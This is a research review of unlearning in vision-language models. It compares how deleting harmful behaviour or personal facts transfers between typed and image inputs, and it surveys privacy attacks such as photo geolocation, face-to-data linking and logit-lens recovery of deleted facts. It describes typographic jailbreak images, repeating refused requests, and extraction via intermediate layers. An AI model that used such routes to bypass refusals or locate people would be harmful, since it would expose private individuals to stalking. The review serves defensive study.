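In July 2026, Balaji, Ren and colleagues published a fuller comparison, *One Modality to Forget Them All*. It uses the same loss on three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a small projector, InstructBLIP-7B first compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS-9B feeds in the image through extra attention layers spread across the language model.

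For deletion by text, the researchers trained each model on 1,500 typed harmful requests and tested it on 500 FigStep images. For deletion by image, they trained on 1,500 attacks from JailBreakV and tested on 72 typed questions they wrote themselves, six on each of 12 topics that the images had covered. They scored every answer twice, once with LlamaGuard 4 and once by searching for 28 phrases typical of refusals, where an answer with none of those phrases counted as a non-refusal.

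| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Unsafe, before → after | Non-refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text | Images | 33.8% → 0.4% | 85.6% → 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | Text | Images | 12.4% → 0.0% | 96.6% → 4.4% |
| IDEFICS | Text | Images | 0.3% → 0.0% | 92.6% → 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Images | Text | 36.1% → 13.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP | Images | Text | 15.3% → 2.8% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
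| IDEFICS | Images | Text | 31.9% → 9.7% | 100% → 31.9% |

Deletion by text carried over almost completely to the FigStep images, with both measures below 5% in every model. The unsafe rate for IDEFICS is weak evidence of this, though, because the model hardly ever gave unsafe answers to these images before deletion.

Deleting harmful knowledge using images left more of it behind. The unsafe rates for typed questions correspond to ten answers out of 72 for LLaVA, seven for IDEFICS and two for InstructBLIP. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 8% to 24% for LLaVA and 1% to 10% for InstructBLIP.

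Even so, deletion using images also reduced unsafe answers to typed questions, by 61% for LLaVA, 70% for IDEFICS and 82% for InstructBLIP. On image attacks like the ones used in training, the reductions were 95%, 72% and 96%. IDEFICS therefore showed almost no gap between the two kinds of input when LlamaGuard judged its answers, but its refusal rates differed widely. It refused every image attack but only about two thirds of the typed questions.

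Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one connects images to text. They suggest that InstructBLIP's 32 vectors tie the two kinds of input closely together, while LLaVA's projector leaves them easier to separate. This is plausible, but they tested only one model of each design, and the models also use different vision encoders.

The results also vary between runs. In a second experiment with the same set-up for deletion by image, the unsafe rate on typed questions was 16.7% for LLaVA and again 2.8% for InstructBLIP, but fell from 9.7% to 1.4% for IDEFICS. This moved IDEFICS from near LLaVA to below InstructBLIP.

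### Written requests in more varied images

FigStep's images all follow one style, so Balaji and colleagues made another 90 images of written requests in 11 styles, varying the wording, language and framing. They showed these to the models that had been trained on text to unlearn harmful requests on the same topics. LlamaGuard classified 16.3% of LLaVA's answers as unsafe, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's.

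The paper's introduction says attackers recover up to 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviours, a much higher range. Those figures count non-refusals, meaning any answer without one of the 28 phrases. Some of the models' answers kept repeating the question or claimed not to know, which would not help an attacker. The range of 16% to 39% is closer to what "recover" suggests.

It is harder to establish whether the images recovered anything, because the paper gives no rate for the unedited models on this set. If LLaVA originally gave unsafe answers to 60% of these images, a rate of 16% after deletion would mean that most of the deletion had held, but if the original rate was 20%, hardly any of it had. The FigStep rates can't replace the missing ones, because the two sets clearly differ in how often they draw out unsafe answers. IDEFICS gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of FigStep's images before any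 deletion and to 39.4% of the new images after it.

The experiment also lacks typed versions of the same requests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using an image. The new images changed the phrasing as well as the format, and an indirect or fictional framing might have worked just as well in typed form. The result does show that success on one style of image does not extend to all styles. The numbers are also inconsistent, since nearly all the reported rates are fractions of 104, not of 90.

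Research on ordinary safety training suggests a possible mechanism. *Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes the weaker safety of models with vision to a shift in their internal vectors. Adding an image moves these vectors away from those produced by text-only inputs, and safety behaviour learned on text does not transfer well to the shifted vectors. Images in an unfamiliar style might cause a larger shift than FigStep's images do, but Balaji and colleagues did not measure this.

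### How often do the automatic judges get it wrong?

To check the two automatic measures, Balaji and colleagues had three people label 175 of the same answers without knowing which model produced them. All three chose the same label for 63% of the answers, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. By these labels, deletion lowered the share of unsafe answers by 36 percentage points, which confirms the overall effect.

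When LlamaGuard flagged an answer as unsafe, it was right 90% of the time, but it found only 51% of the answers that people considered unsafe. It missed 74% of the unsafe answers from models that had undergone deletion, because these models often complied partially or in less obvious ways. When the search for refusal phrases flagged an answer as unsafe, it was right 69% of the time, and it found 72% of the unsafe answers. It missed answers that contained a refusal phrase but still gave harmful information.

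If a judge's error rates are known, they give a rough correction:

$$\text{true unsafe share} \approx \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{share of unsafe answers found}}.$$

Correcting for LlamaGuard's overall error rates raises LLaVA's 13.9% on typed questions to about 25%. If LlamaGuard finds only 26% of unsafe answers after deletion and its precision stays at 90%, the figure becomes 48%. The same corrections raise the 0.4% for FigStep images to between 0.7% and 1.4%, which is still very low. The good result for deletion by text therefore holds after correction, but the leak in the other direction may be considerably larger than reported.

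No single correction factor can convert all the published rates. Applying the higher error rate to the 39.4% for IDEFICS on the varied images would give 136%, which is impossible, so the judge must have made fewer mistakes on that set than on the sample that people checked.

Chakraborty and colleagues had noticed the opposite error, with their automatic measures, including an earlier version of LlamaGuard, sometimes flagging harmless answers as harmful. Labels from three volunteers still ranked the methods in the same order, with text-only deletion ahead, so a ranking can be correct even when the measured rates are inaccurate.

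### Which part of the model has to change?

Balaji and colleagues repeated the deletion by image, changing only one part of the model at a time. Changing the language model lowered the rate of unsafe answers to typed questions in all three models, but changing the vision encoder or the part that connects it to the language model did not lower the rate in any of them.

For LLaVA, part of this result follows from the design. Typed text bypasses the vision encoder and the projector, so editing those parts left its scores on typed questions exactly the same. With image attacks, changing only the vision encoder lowered unsafe answers from 51.1% to 45.7%, whereas changing the language model lowered them to 1.9%. The harmful behaviour therefore seems to depend mainly on the language model, even when the request comes as an image.

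Changing the language model and the connecting part together gave mixed results. Unsafe answers to typed questions fell to 11.1% for LLaVA, lower than when only the language model was changed, but only to 18.1% for IDEFICS. For InstructBLIP, the paper describes the combined edit as equivalent to changing the language model alone, but its figures show that the combined edit raised unsafe answers to image attacks from 26.9% to 42.0%. The deletion therefore failed even on the kind of input used in training.

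### CrossInf, a more selective deletion

Since only the language model mattered for transfer, Balaji and colleagues looked for the places within it where a change would carry over best. Their method, CrossInf, divides the language model into blocks, each consisting of one LoRA addition in one layer. It gives every block $b$ a score,

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, g_{b,i}^{\text{probe}\,\top}\, C_b^{-1}\, g_{b,j}^{\text{forget}} \Big|.$$

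The vector $g_{b,j}^{\text{forget}}$ summarises how strongly forget example $j$ would change the block during training, and $g_{b,i}^{\text{probe}}$ does the same for an example $i$ of the other kind of input. The matrix $C_b$ adjusts for the usual size of the changes in that block. A high score means that training the block on the forget set should also affect the other kind of input. CrossInf then trains only the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or 50% of blocks on the original forget set. It uses the examples of the other kind only to score blocks.

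CrossInf used images to delete harmful knowledge, and this lowered the rate of unsafe answers to typed questions from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA, from 9.7% to zero for IDEFICS and from 2.8% to zero for InstructBLIP. When the requests were written in varied images, LlamaGuard found no unsafe answers from any of the three models at the best settings. Scoring the blocks increased training time by 4% to 9%.

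CrossInf looks less effective when measured by refusals. After CrossInf, LLaVA failed to refuse 43.1% of the typed questions, slightly more than the 40.3% after ordinary deletion. Balaji and colleagues explain that many of these answers were repetitive or confused and contained nothing harmful. Such answers are better than harmful ones, but they mean that the model had not learned to handle these questions properly. LlamaGuard also passed as safe one answer that all three annotators considered unsafe.

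For the varied images, the researchers report non-refusal rates of 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS, using whichever share of blocks worked best for each model on that test. With the shares they had adopted for their main experiments, the rates are 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%. InstructBLIP's rate is then worse than the 57.7% it had without CrossInf.

On typed questions, IDEFICS improved by seven answers out of 72, which is also only one more than the difference between the two ordinary runs. The paper does not specify whether the examples used to score the blocks were separate from the 72 test questions. CrossInf looks promising for LLaVA, where the gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but the zeros depend on a judge that misses many unsafe answers from models like these.

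### Does the model lose the knowledge or learn to avoid the question?

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeEraser*, using a benchmark of 2,400 harmful images and 600 harmless ones. Many of the questions refer to "the object" or "the activity" in a picture, so how dangerous a question is depends partly on the picture. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 models to forget harmful answers to questions about the harmful images, then asked the same questions about harmless ones.

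Before deletion, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 64.1% of the harmful image-and-question pairs. Four deletion methods each lowered this rate, the usual measure of success, to 2.7% or less, and the rates were no higher on pairs the model had not seen in training.

But with harmless pictures, the refusal rate on the benchmark was 100% for all four. Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to react to the wording of the questions rather than forgetting harmful knowledge. Adding training examples that paired the same questions with harmless pictures and normal answers lowered the refusal rate to about 30%, while unsafe answers stayed at 5.5% or less.

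Only the method that trains on refusals refused the harmful questions. The other three gave meaningless answers instead, so their score of 100% on harmless pictures probably counts meaningless answers too. Some of the questions ask for something harmful whatever the picture shows, such as hurtful remarks about the people in it, and a model is right to refuse those.

The test still exposes a weakness in the other studies. Chakraborty and colleagues checked that their models could answer ordinary questions about pictures, but they didn't check whether the models would still follow a harmless request written in a FigStep-style image. A model that refused every request in that format, harmless or not, would get a perfect score on FigStep.

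*SafeEraser* also tried writing keywords into the images, which raised the rate of unsafe answers only slightly, to between 3% and 4% for the two methods tested. Both methods had trained the model on images and questions together, and the attack added words to the picture without changing the typed question. The attack was therefore a narrower test than the varied images that Balaji and colleagues used against text-based deletion.

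Researchers working on text-only models have a more direct test of hazardous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it measures deletion by how many of these questions the model still answers correctly. The questions are multiple-choice, so the results depend less on the model's willingness to answer, since picking an option gives no one instructions.

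Balaji and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no equivalent existed for multimodal models. The experiments on harmful requests therefore do not show whether an image could lead a model to give technical facts that it no longer gives in answer to typed questions.

### Why do harmful requests behave differently from personal facts?

These results differ from UNLINK-VL's mainly in how well deletion by text carries over to images. In UNLINK-VL, deleting facts by name carried over poorly to pictures, but for harmful requests to LLaVA, deletion by text was about as effective on FigStep images as on text. The results for deletion by image look more alike. By LlamaGuard's count, it was 65% as effective on typed harmful requests to LLaVA as on image attacks, which is within the range UNLINK-VL found for facts, and the percentage was higher in the other two models. The main puzzle is therefore why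 deletion by text works so well on images when the target is harmful behaviour. There are three hypotheses, but no experiment has settled the question.

One possible explanation is that the model learns a general habit of refusing harmful requests, whatever form they take. A request for weapon-making instructions is recognisable by its type, but a question about where Mara Ellingsen lives looks like a question about anyone else's home, so the model has to identify her before it can treat the question differently. The PPU-Bench results fit this explanation, because deletion by picture carried over fully to names when the forget set contained the same category of sensitive facts for everyone.

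Balaji and colleagues found some internal evidence for it too. They compared LLaVA's internal vectors for harmful images before and after deletion by text, on a scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was still 0.95, although the share of FigStep images that the model failed to refuse had fallen from 86% to 1%. The model apparently processed the images much as before and changed only how it responded. However, refusal training alone is not enough for transfer. In UNLINK-VL, it carried over from names to pictures about as badly as the other methods did.

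Another hypothesis is that text-only deletion looks more general than it is because FigStep's images contain written words. A model that can read them gets the same request it would get from typed text, and doesn't have to recognise a face and then connect it with a stored fact. But this can't be the whole explanation, because text-only deletion also worked against Jailbreak in Pieces, where the image can show an object such as drug equipment instead of a written request. Familiar kinds of objects may be easier to recognise than individual people.

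The third possible explanation is the age of the models. Chakraborty, Balaji and their colleagues used models from 2023 or early 2024, while the UNLINK-VL results come mainly from Qwen3-VL. But if recognition matters, age should have the opposite effect, because LLaVA identifies what a picture shows in later layers than several newer models do.

A newer model has shown a similar advantage for text. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used NPO to suppress unsafe answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B. They wrote each training example in several forms, including the original image with its question and a text description with the same question. Mixtures with a lot of text generally worked best in both models. After training on 1,000 text examples, LLaVA refused or gave an irrelevant answer to 58.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 35.3% after training on 1,000 examples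 of images with questions.

That measure cannot distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand the question, and the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. In a second experiment in the same paper, training only on text gave 46.3% and training only on images with questions gave 46.0%. Mixing the two gave the best results, about 97%, but the model then also refused or answered irrelevantly on 30% to 35% of safe requests, up from 10.6% before any training.

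A proper test of the three hypotheses would delete personal facts and harmful behaviours from the same model, using the same loss, and then ask about each through typed text, words written in an image and pictures of the subject. If harmful behaviour still carried over to pictures and personal facts did not, the model's age could not explain the difference. Comparing the results for words in an image with those for pictures would show how much depends on the model's ability to read the request.

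## What does a photograph of a person let an attacker obtain?

An attacker who has a photograph of a person can ask a model about them without knowing their name. The model may have stored details about that person in training, or it may infer them from what the picture shows. The attacker may also identify the person and search the web for them. Unlearning can remove only the stored details, and inference alone can reveal a lot. For example, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Where You Think* that Gemini-3-Flash could place about a quarter of ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken.

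### One snapshot and three ways to an address

Suppose a stranger has a snapshot of Mara Ellingsen outside her front door and wants to know where she lives. A model might recall Tromsø from her profile, or recognise the town from a bus stop and the mountains behind the house. A face search might also lead to her name and then to an online directory. Suppose these have a 60%, 20% and 30% chance of working, figures invented for illustration, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

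$$1 - (1-0.6)(1-0.2)(1-0.3) \approx 78\%.$$

Perfectly deleting her profile reduces the 60% to zero. The stranger then still has a chance of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 44\%$, even though the model no longer stores anything about her.

To block the inference as well, the developer would have to remove general skills. Even if the model could no longer connect that bus stop and those mountains with Tromsø, it could narrow down the region from the vegetation and the language on the signs, so the developer would also have to remove some of its ability to read and its knowledge of geography. Training the model to decline questions about where people live would do less damage, but the model would still be able to infer the answers.

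*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as making a model forget the private facts it has linked to a picture while keeping its ability to describe what the picture shows. Anyone who uploads a face has already seen it, so removing that ability would protect nobody.

### Personal data missing from the page

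Models that answer questions about scanned documents provided early evidence that an image can help extract stored personal data. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) tested three of these models: Donut, Pix2Struct and PaLI-3. They blanked out the answer on a page from the training data, then asked the same question used in training. A model that still answered correctly had either memorised the answer or worked it out from the rest of the page.

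To tell these apart, the researchers trained a second copy of each model without 4,654 of the answers. If $E$ is the set of answers that the normal model recovered and $G$ is the set that the second copy recovered, the memorised answers are those in $E$ but not in $G$:

$$M = E \setminus G.$$

Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers (1.4%) at its highest image resolution and 756 (16%) at its lowest. Pinto and colleagues suggest that memorising the answer helps a model more when the page is too blurred to read. The personal details that the models revealed were mostly names, places such as travel destinations, and serial numbers. Some of these details occurred only once in the training data.

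Two copies of a model can also differ by chance, so the researchers trained models on 50 random selections of the data, with each answer in 25 of them. They then compared how often models recovered an answer when they had and hadn't seen it. For most answers in $M$, only models that had seen the answer could recover it, which supports the simpler method.

The wording of the question mattered more than the image. Rewording the question prevented more extractions than tilting the page, shifting it or changing its brightness. Given the right question and an unrelated page, Donut still gave 4 of the answers and Pix2Struct gave 21, while the right page with an unrelated question produced none. The text on the page also helped, since removing all of it cut the number of answers extracted from Donut from 63 to 26.

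PaLI-3, the largest of the three models at 5 billion weights, revealed no unique personal details at its highest resolution. Most of the blanked-out answers it supplied came from general knowledge. These are small, specialised models from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the experiment showed that an attacker can extract a detail that appeared only once in the training data.

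Pinto and colleagues also found an effective defence, which was to add copies of the training pages with the answers removed and teach the models to reply that the answer was not present. This left two extractable answers in Donut and none in the other models, and it raised scores on ordinary documents by 1.2 to 3.4 points. A general assistant can't always reply this way when a picture lacks the answer, because users expect it to know things that the picture does not show.

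### Private text that is irrelevant to the task

Training images can also contain private text unrelated to what the model is learning, such as a username in the corner of a screenshot. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) pasted invented usernames and ID numbers onto images, then used the images to train LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL to answer ordinary questions. The pasted text never helped with an answer. But models learn from small batches of examples, and within one batch a username can coincide with certain answers by chance, so the weights adjust to it slightly.

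When the researchers later showed Qwen-VL images with only the usernames and asked for the matching ID numbers, it got none right. However, a probe trained on the model's internal vectors identified with over 90% accuracy whether a username had appeared in the model's training data. Ju and colleagues conclude that the model had internally linked the usernames to their numbers.

Each group contained only five usernames, which were visible in the images, so the probe could separate the groups by learning the names. Even before the training, it reached 85.5% when the question was about the username itself. The improvement after training suggests that the model had become familiar with the names, but not that anyone could extract the numbers.

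The set-up also made memorisation more likely. Five usernames were spread over half the images, so each appeared on about one image in ten, far more often than a private person's details would appear in real training data. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that existing attacks cannot extract information from such weak signals.

### Facts attached to a face

Ma and colleagues built FIUBench to test a more direct risk, that a model will reveal a stranger's medical or criminal record when shown a photograph of their face. It contains 400 computer-generated faces, each with an invented name, address, health record and criminal history, and 20 questions per face. The researchers taught these facts to two models, then applied four unlearning methods to the facts about 5% of the people.

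They measured how many keywords from the true answers the model still gave. They also ran a membership inference test, which uses the probabilities of the least likely words in an answer to estimate whether that answer was in the training data. A higher score suggests more of the information remains. The results below are for LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B. The last column averages several measures of how well the model still worked on other material.

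| Model | Keywords given | Membership score | Remaining ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the deleted people | 13.3% | 12.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0% | 13.0 | 42.5 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9% | 12.6 | 61.6 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on other people | 41.2% | 42.1 | 78.2 |
| Refusal training | 6.9% | 64.2 | 64.5 |

A model that had never learned about these people still gave 13.3% of the keywords, so guessing achieves roughly that rate. The refusal-trained model gave fewer, but its membership score was by far the highest. Ma and colleagues conclude that it still stored the facts it refused to give. Their description of the score leaves some doubt because it refers to the "generated answer". If this means the model's own reply, a refusal that it repeats with high confidence could also raise the score.

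FIUBench has only one picture of each person, so a model could learn to recognise the picture without learning the face. An attacker would usually have a different photograph. It is also uncertain how well models learn the facts about each person. Ma and colleagues report high scores after training, but Kwon and colleagues found only weak recall after training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same dataset.

Gradient difference lowered the membership score more when it changed only the projector (to 12.6) than when it changed only the language model (to 18.8). Cutting the link between the face and the facts at the projector might therefore be enough to stop an attacker who has only a photograph. But typed text bypasses the projector, so anyone who learns the person's name could still ask the model for the facts.

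### Matching a face to a phone number

Many multimodal models take their vision encoder from CLIP, a type of model that scores how well an image and a caption match. In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) tested whether such a model can link faces to private data. They trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. They also trained one of them on about 60,000 pairs that linked the faces of 774 invented people to details such as phone numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers.

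For each face, the model ranked 2,001 captions, only one of which was correct. If the correct caption for face $i$ came in place $r_i$, the score over $N$ faces is

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A model that always ranked the correct caption first would score 1, and a random order would score about 0.004. The model trained on the private data scored 0.236. The model that wasn't trained on it scored 0.001, probably because the list also contained harmless descriptions, which match a picture of a face better than a sentence with a stranger's phone number does.

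CLIP does not write text, so an attacker would need a list of phone numbers that already includes the right one. This makes the leak more useful for confirming a guess than for discovering an unknown number. Selvas-Sala and colleagues did not connect their models to a language model, so it's unknown whether a chatbot built on such an encoder could produce the number.

They tested nine ways to delete the links. The table below compares four of them with the model before deletion and the model that never saw the private data:

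| Model | Retrieval of deleted links | Accuracy on general images | Match for other facts about the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.236 | 63.8% | 0.321 |
| Harmless captions | 0.055 | 62.9% | 0.288 |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 54.8% | 0.212 |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 63.8% | 0.210 |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 63.4% | 0.024 |
| Never saw the private data | 0.001 | 63.3% | 0.143 |

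Retraining with harmless captions left some of the links in place, and shuffling the captions damaged the model's general ability. CLIPErase looks excellent in the first two columns, but it also destroyed links that the researchers had not meant to delete. For those links, the match between face and caption fell well below that of a model that had never seen them. A score that low could itself reveal that someone had deleted this type of information.

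The same problem arises in models that answer in text. Someone may want a model to forget their medical condition but remember their job, and both facts depend on recognising the same face. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt MLLMU-Bench around such requests. In its tests, standard deletion methods either left the chosen detail accessible or damaged the model's knowledge of the person's other details. The paper's own method did better by filtering the model's internal vectors while it runs, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

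### Working out where someone took a photo

The best evidence that models can infer private information from new pictures comes from Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*. They took 500 photos in California with their own phones, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models for the address. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the limit that California's privacy law sets for "precise geolocation". For comparison, they gave the task to 268 people who had little experience with it but could search the internet.

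| Guesser | Gave a checkable address | Within 564 m, all photos | Median error when it gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6% | 4.9% | 3.4 km |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 seem safer mainly because they rarely gave an address. When Luo and colleagues changed the instructions, GPT-4o gave an address for 73.8% of the photos it had previously left unanswered. The address was within the limit for 11.6% of those photos, so GPT-4o was able to locate some of the photos it had left unanswered.

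Even a precise guess does not give an attacker the home address, because a circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which can contain thousands of homes. The models also did worse on pictures of private homes than on portraits taken elsewhere. But the guess still saves a stalker most of the search, because a stalker who knows the neighbourhood can compare the photo with the houses there.

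Shi and colleagues tested newer models on 525 outdoor photos from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and pictures that directly revealed their location. Gemini-3-Flash located 25.7% of the photos to within one kilometre and 58.5% to within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per photo. GPT-5-mini located 17.0% and 48.4% to within the same distances. General features such as climate and terrain mostly helped the models find the region, while small local details helped them find the exact spot.

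These figures may include some recall, because all but 46 of the photos came from existing datasets that may have been in the models' training data. Shi and colleagues also assume that the attacker's model can search the web. Luo and colleagues used new photos, so their results are better evidence of inference. Results also depend on the type of photo. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best models could place up to 49% of street-level images within a kilometre.

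Since the clues are in the picture, people can protect themselves by editing it before they post it. Shi and colleagues' software replaces a few revealing details with ones that suggest another place. With these edits, Gemini-3-Flash placed 3.8% of photos within a kilometre of their true location, down from 25.7%. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a different kind of image editing and reports rates below 5%, in tests that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither defence helps with photos that are already online or that someone else posts.

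### Inferring personal traits

Models can also combine clues from several pictures. A uniform in one photo might reveal a person's employer, and a school gate in another might reveal where their children go to school. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 36 kinds of private information and found that the main risk came from their ability to reason about what they saw and link it across images. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) used several cooperating AI agents to build profiles from people's everyday photos, including guesses about personality and leadership.

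Earlier results conflict, partly because researchers measured different abilities. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) describes one study in which models struggled to recognise private details in images, such as credit card numbers, and another in which they could already infer private traits from social media photos. Personality is harder to verify than location. A personality profile that sounds confident may be wrong, but it can still harm the person if someone believes it.

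Refusals offer uneven protection here too. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) examined requests to transform pictures of people in ways that involved sensitive traits, such as sexual orientation. GPT refused more often than Gemini, but it sometimes complied when given the same request and picture again, so an attacker may succeed by repeating a refused request.

### From a face to a name to a web search

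An attacker who can identify the person in a photo can find personal information about them even if the model has stored none. In 2024, two Harvard students combined Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses with PimEyes, a face search service, to identify strangers in Boston, as MacRumors (2026) reports. Their project, I-XRAY, matched faces to public data and returned names, phone numbers and home addresses, according to Android Authority. The students said they would not release it.

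AI agents can now do much of the searching. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether agents with web search could identify people from real online profiles with the identifying details removed. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agents started from written descriptions, not photos, so the experiment covers only the search. A face search or a description of what a photo shows could provide the starting point.

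Some models avoid identifying people in images. *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, found that GPT-4o often answered "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person was in an image, even after it had seen a labelled picture of them. When asked why, GPT-4o cited safety training and privacy law, but a model's account of its own training may be wrong and is not a statement of OpenAI's policy. Such a refusal also does not stop someone from using a separate face search and giving the model the name.

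Meta has been considering adding face recognition to its glasses. In February 2026 it told the *New York Times*, in a statement quoted by MacRumors, that it was "still thinking through options". The possibilities included recognising people the wearer already knows through Meta's services and recognising strangers with public Instagram accounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the plan.

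In June, *WIRED* found code for the feature in an app that millions of people had installed (the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces its report). The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology, according to Android Authority. A company that offers such a feature has to match faces against a database of known people. To protect someone, the company would have to remove them from that database, which is much simpler than changing a language model's weights.

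### What European authorities say about erasure

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities should judge each case separately. According to a summary by Privacy Laws & Business, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely to identify the people whose data went into it, directly or indirectly, and if anyone is very unlikely to extract their data from it.

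In UNLINK-VL, pictures still retrieved most of the facts that researchers had deleted by name, so a developer who tests only typed questions can't show that extraction is very unlikely. A model that has only learned to refuse might also fail, if a determined attacker can get around the refusal. The two conditions cover people whose data went into the model, but not a stranger whom the model locates from a new photograph, although Luo and colleagues point out that European and Californian law both treat location as personal information.

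Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for the erasure of data that a company processed unlawfully. Velli (2024) notes that the EDPB repeated this rule in the opinion. The law firm CMS lists measures that authorities might order if a developer broke the law in training a model, including fines, temporary limits on processing, erasing part or all of the dataset, and retraining the model. Erasing the dataset alone would not remove what the model has already learned. Retraining would, but training even the small models in SALMUBench took about 65 hours on 128 high-end processors.

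The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) examined how organisations in general handle such requests. One problem, according to the law firm Reed Smith, was that some anonymised data instead of deleting it, often so weakly that others could still identify the people concerned. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on anonymisation, which could also affect how developers judge whether a model is anonymous.

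It has also drafted guidelines on collecting web data to train generative AI, under which people should be able to opt out before the collection happens, according to Reed Smith. An opt-out would keep Mara Ellingsen's profile out of future models without unlearning, if she knows about the collection in time and nobody else has posted the same details. The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, Europrivacy reports, so the requirements may still change.

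## Is the information gone from the model or only hidden?

A developer can check whether a model still gives Mara Ellingsen's address by asking it, but checking whether the weights still contain the address is harder. If they do, someone with enough access may be able to extract it, even if the model answers every ordinary question about it with "I don't know".

A successful extraction attack is more informative than a failed one. If an attacker recovers a deleted fact that was not in the input, and guessing or inference from other facts cannot explain the result, the model still contained some of the information. If the attack fails, the fact may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak.

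### Reading an answer from the middle of the model

A model normally turns its internal vectors into words only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies that final step early. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector at the last position of the input after layer $\ell$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. The lens computes

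$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U h_\ell),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, this is the model's ordinary prediction. At earlier layers, it shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Suppose a developer has deleted Mara Ellingsen's address from a model with 32 layers and then asks where she lives. With invented numbers, and treating "Tromsø" as a single token, the lens might show this:

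| Layer | Most likely token | Rank of "Tromsø" | Probability of "Tromsø" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | the | 6,210 | Under 0.1% |
| 16 | Norway | 4 | 6% |
| 22 | Tromsø | 1 | 41% |
| 28 | Oslo | 15 | 0.8% |
| 32 | Bergen | 3,480 | Under 0.1% |

The model answers "Bergen", so a test of its answers would count the deletion as a success. But an attacker who collects the four most likely tokens from each of these five layers gets 20 candidates, including "Tromsø".

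The lens can miss information that is still in the model because it assumes that vectors in the middle layers use the same coordinates as those at the end. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that unlearning may change the coordinates without removing the fact. The paper instead uses a "Jacobian lens", which first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the vector, based on their average effect over many texts.

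### What UnLOK-VQA found in the intermediate layers

Patil and colleagues deleted facts from LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, then used the logit lens to try to recover them. They allowed 20 candidates, the same budget as in their attacks with altered questions and images. The first attack took candidates from the most likely tokens in each layer, the second from tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply between layers, and the third from tokens whose rate of rise or fall changed sharply. In the fourth, they briefly fine-tuned the model on unrelated data before reading the most likely tokens.

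| Deletion objective | Most likely tokens | Sharp rises and falls | Changes in rises and falls | Most likely tokens after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 30.0% | 29.6% | 26.4% | 41.2% |
| False answer | 42.3% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| Refusal | 77.7% | 93.0% | 75.9% | 81.7% |

After plain deletion, reading the model's layers recovered 30.0% of the answers. Changing both the image and the question recovered more, 45.5%, and someone with the weights can do that too.

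Some of the 30.0% may be answers the model read off the picture, as with the altered images. There is also no comparison with a model that never learned the facts, so the figure doesn't measure how many facts remained in the weights. Every question came with an image, so the results give little evidence about images in particular. Patil and colleagues took the basic method from their earlier work on text-only models.

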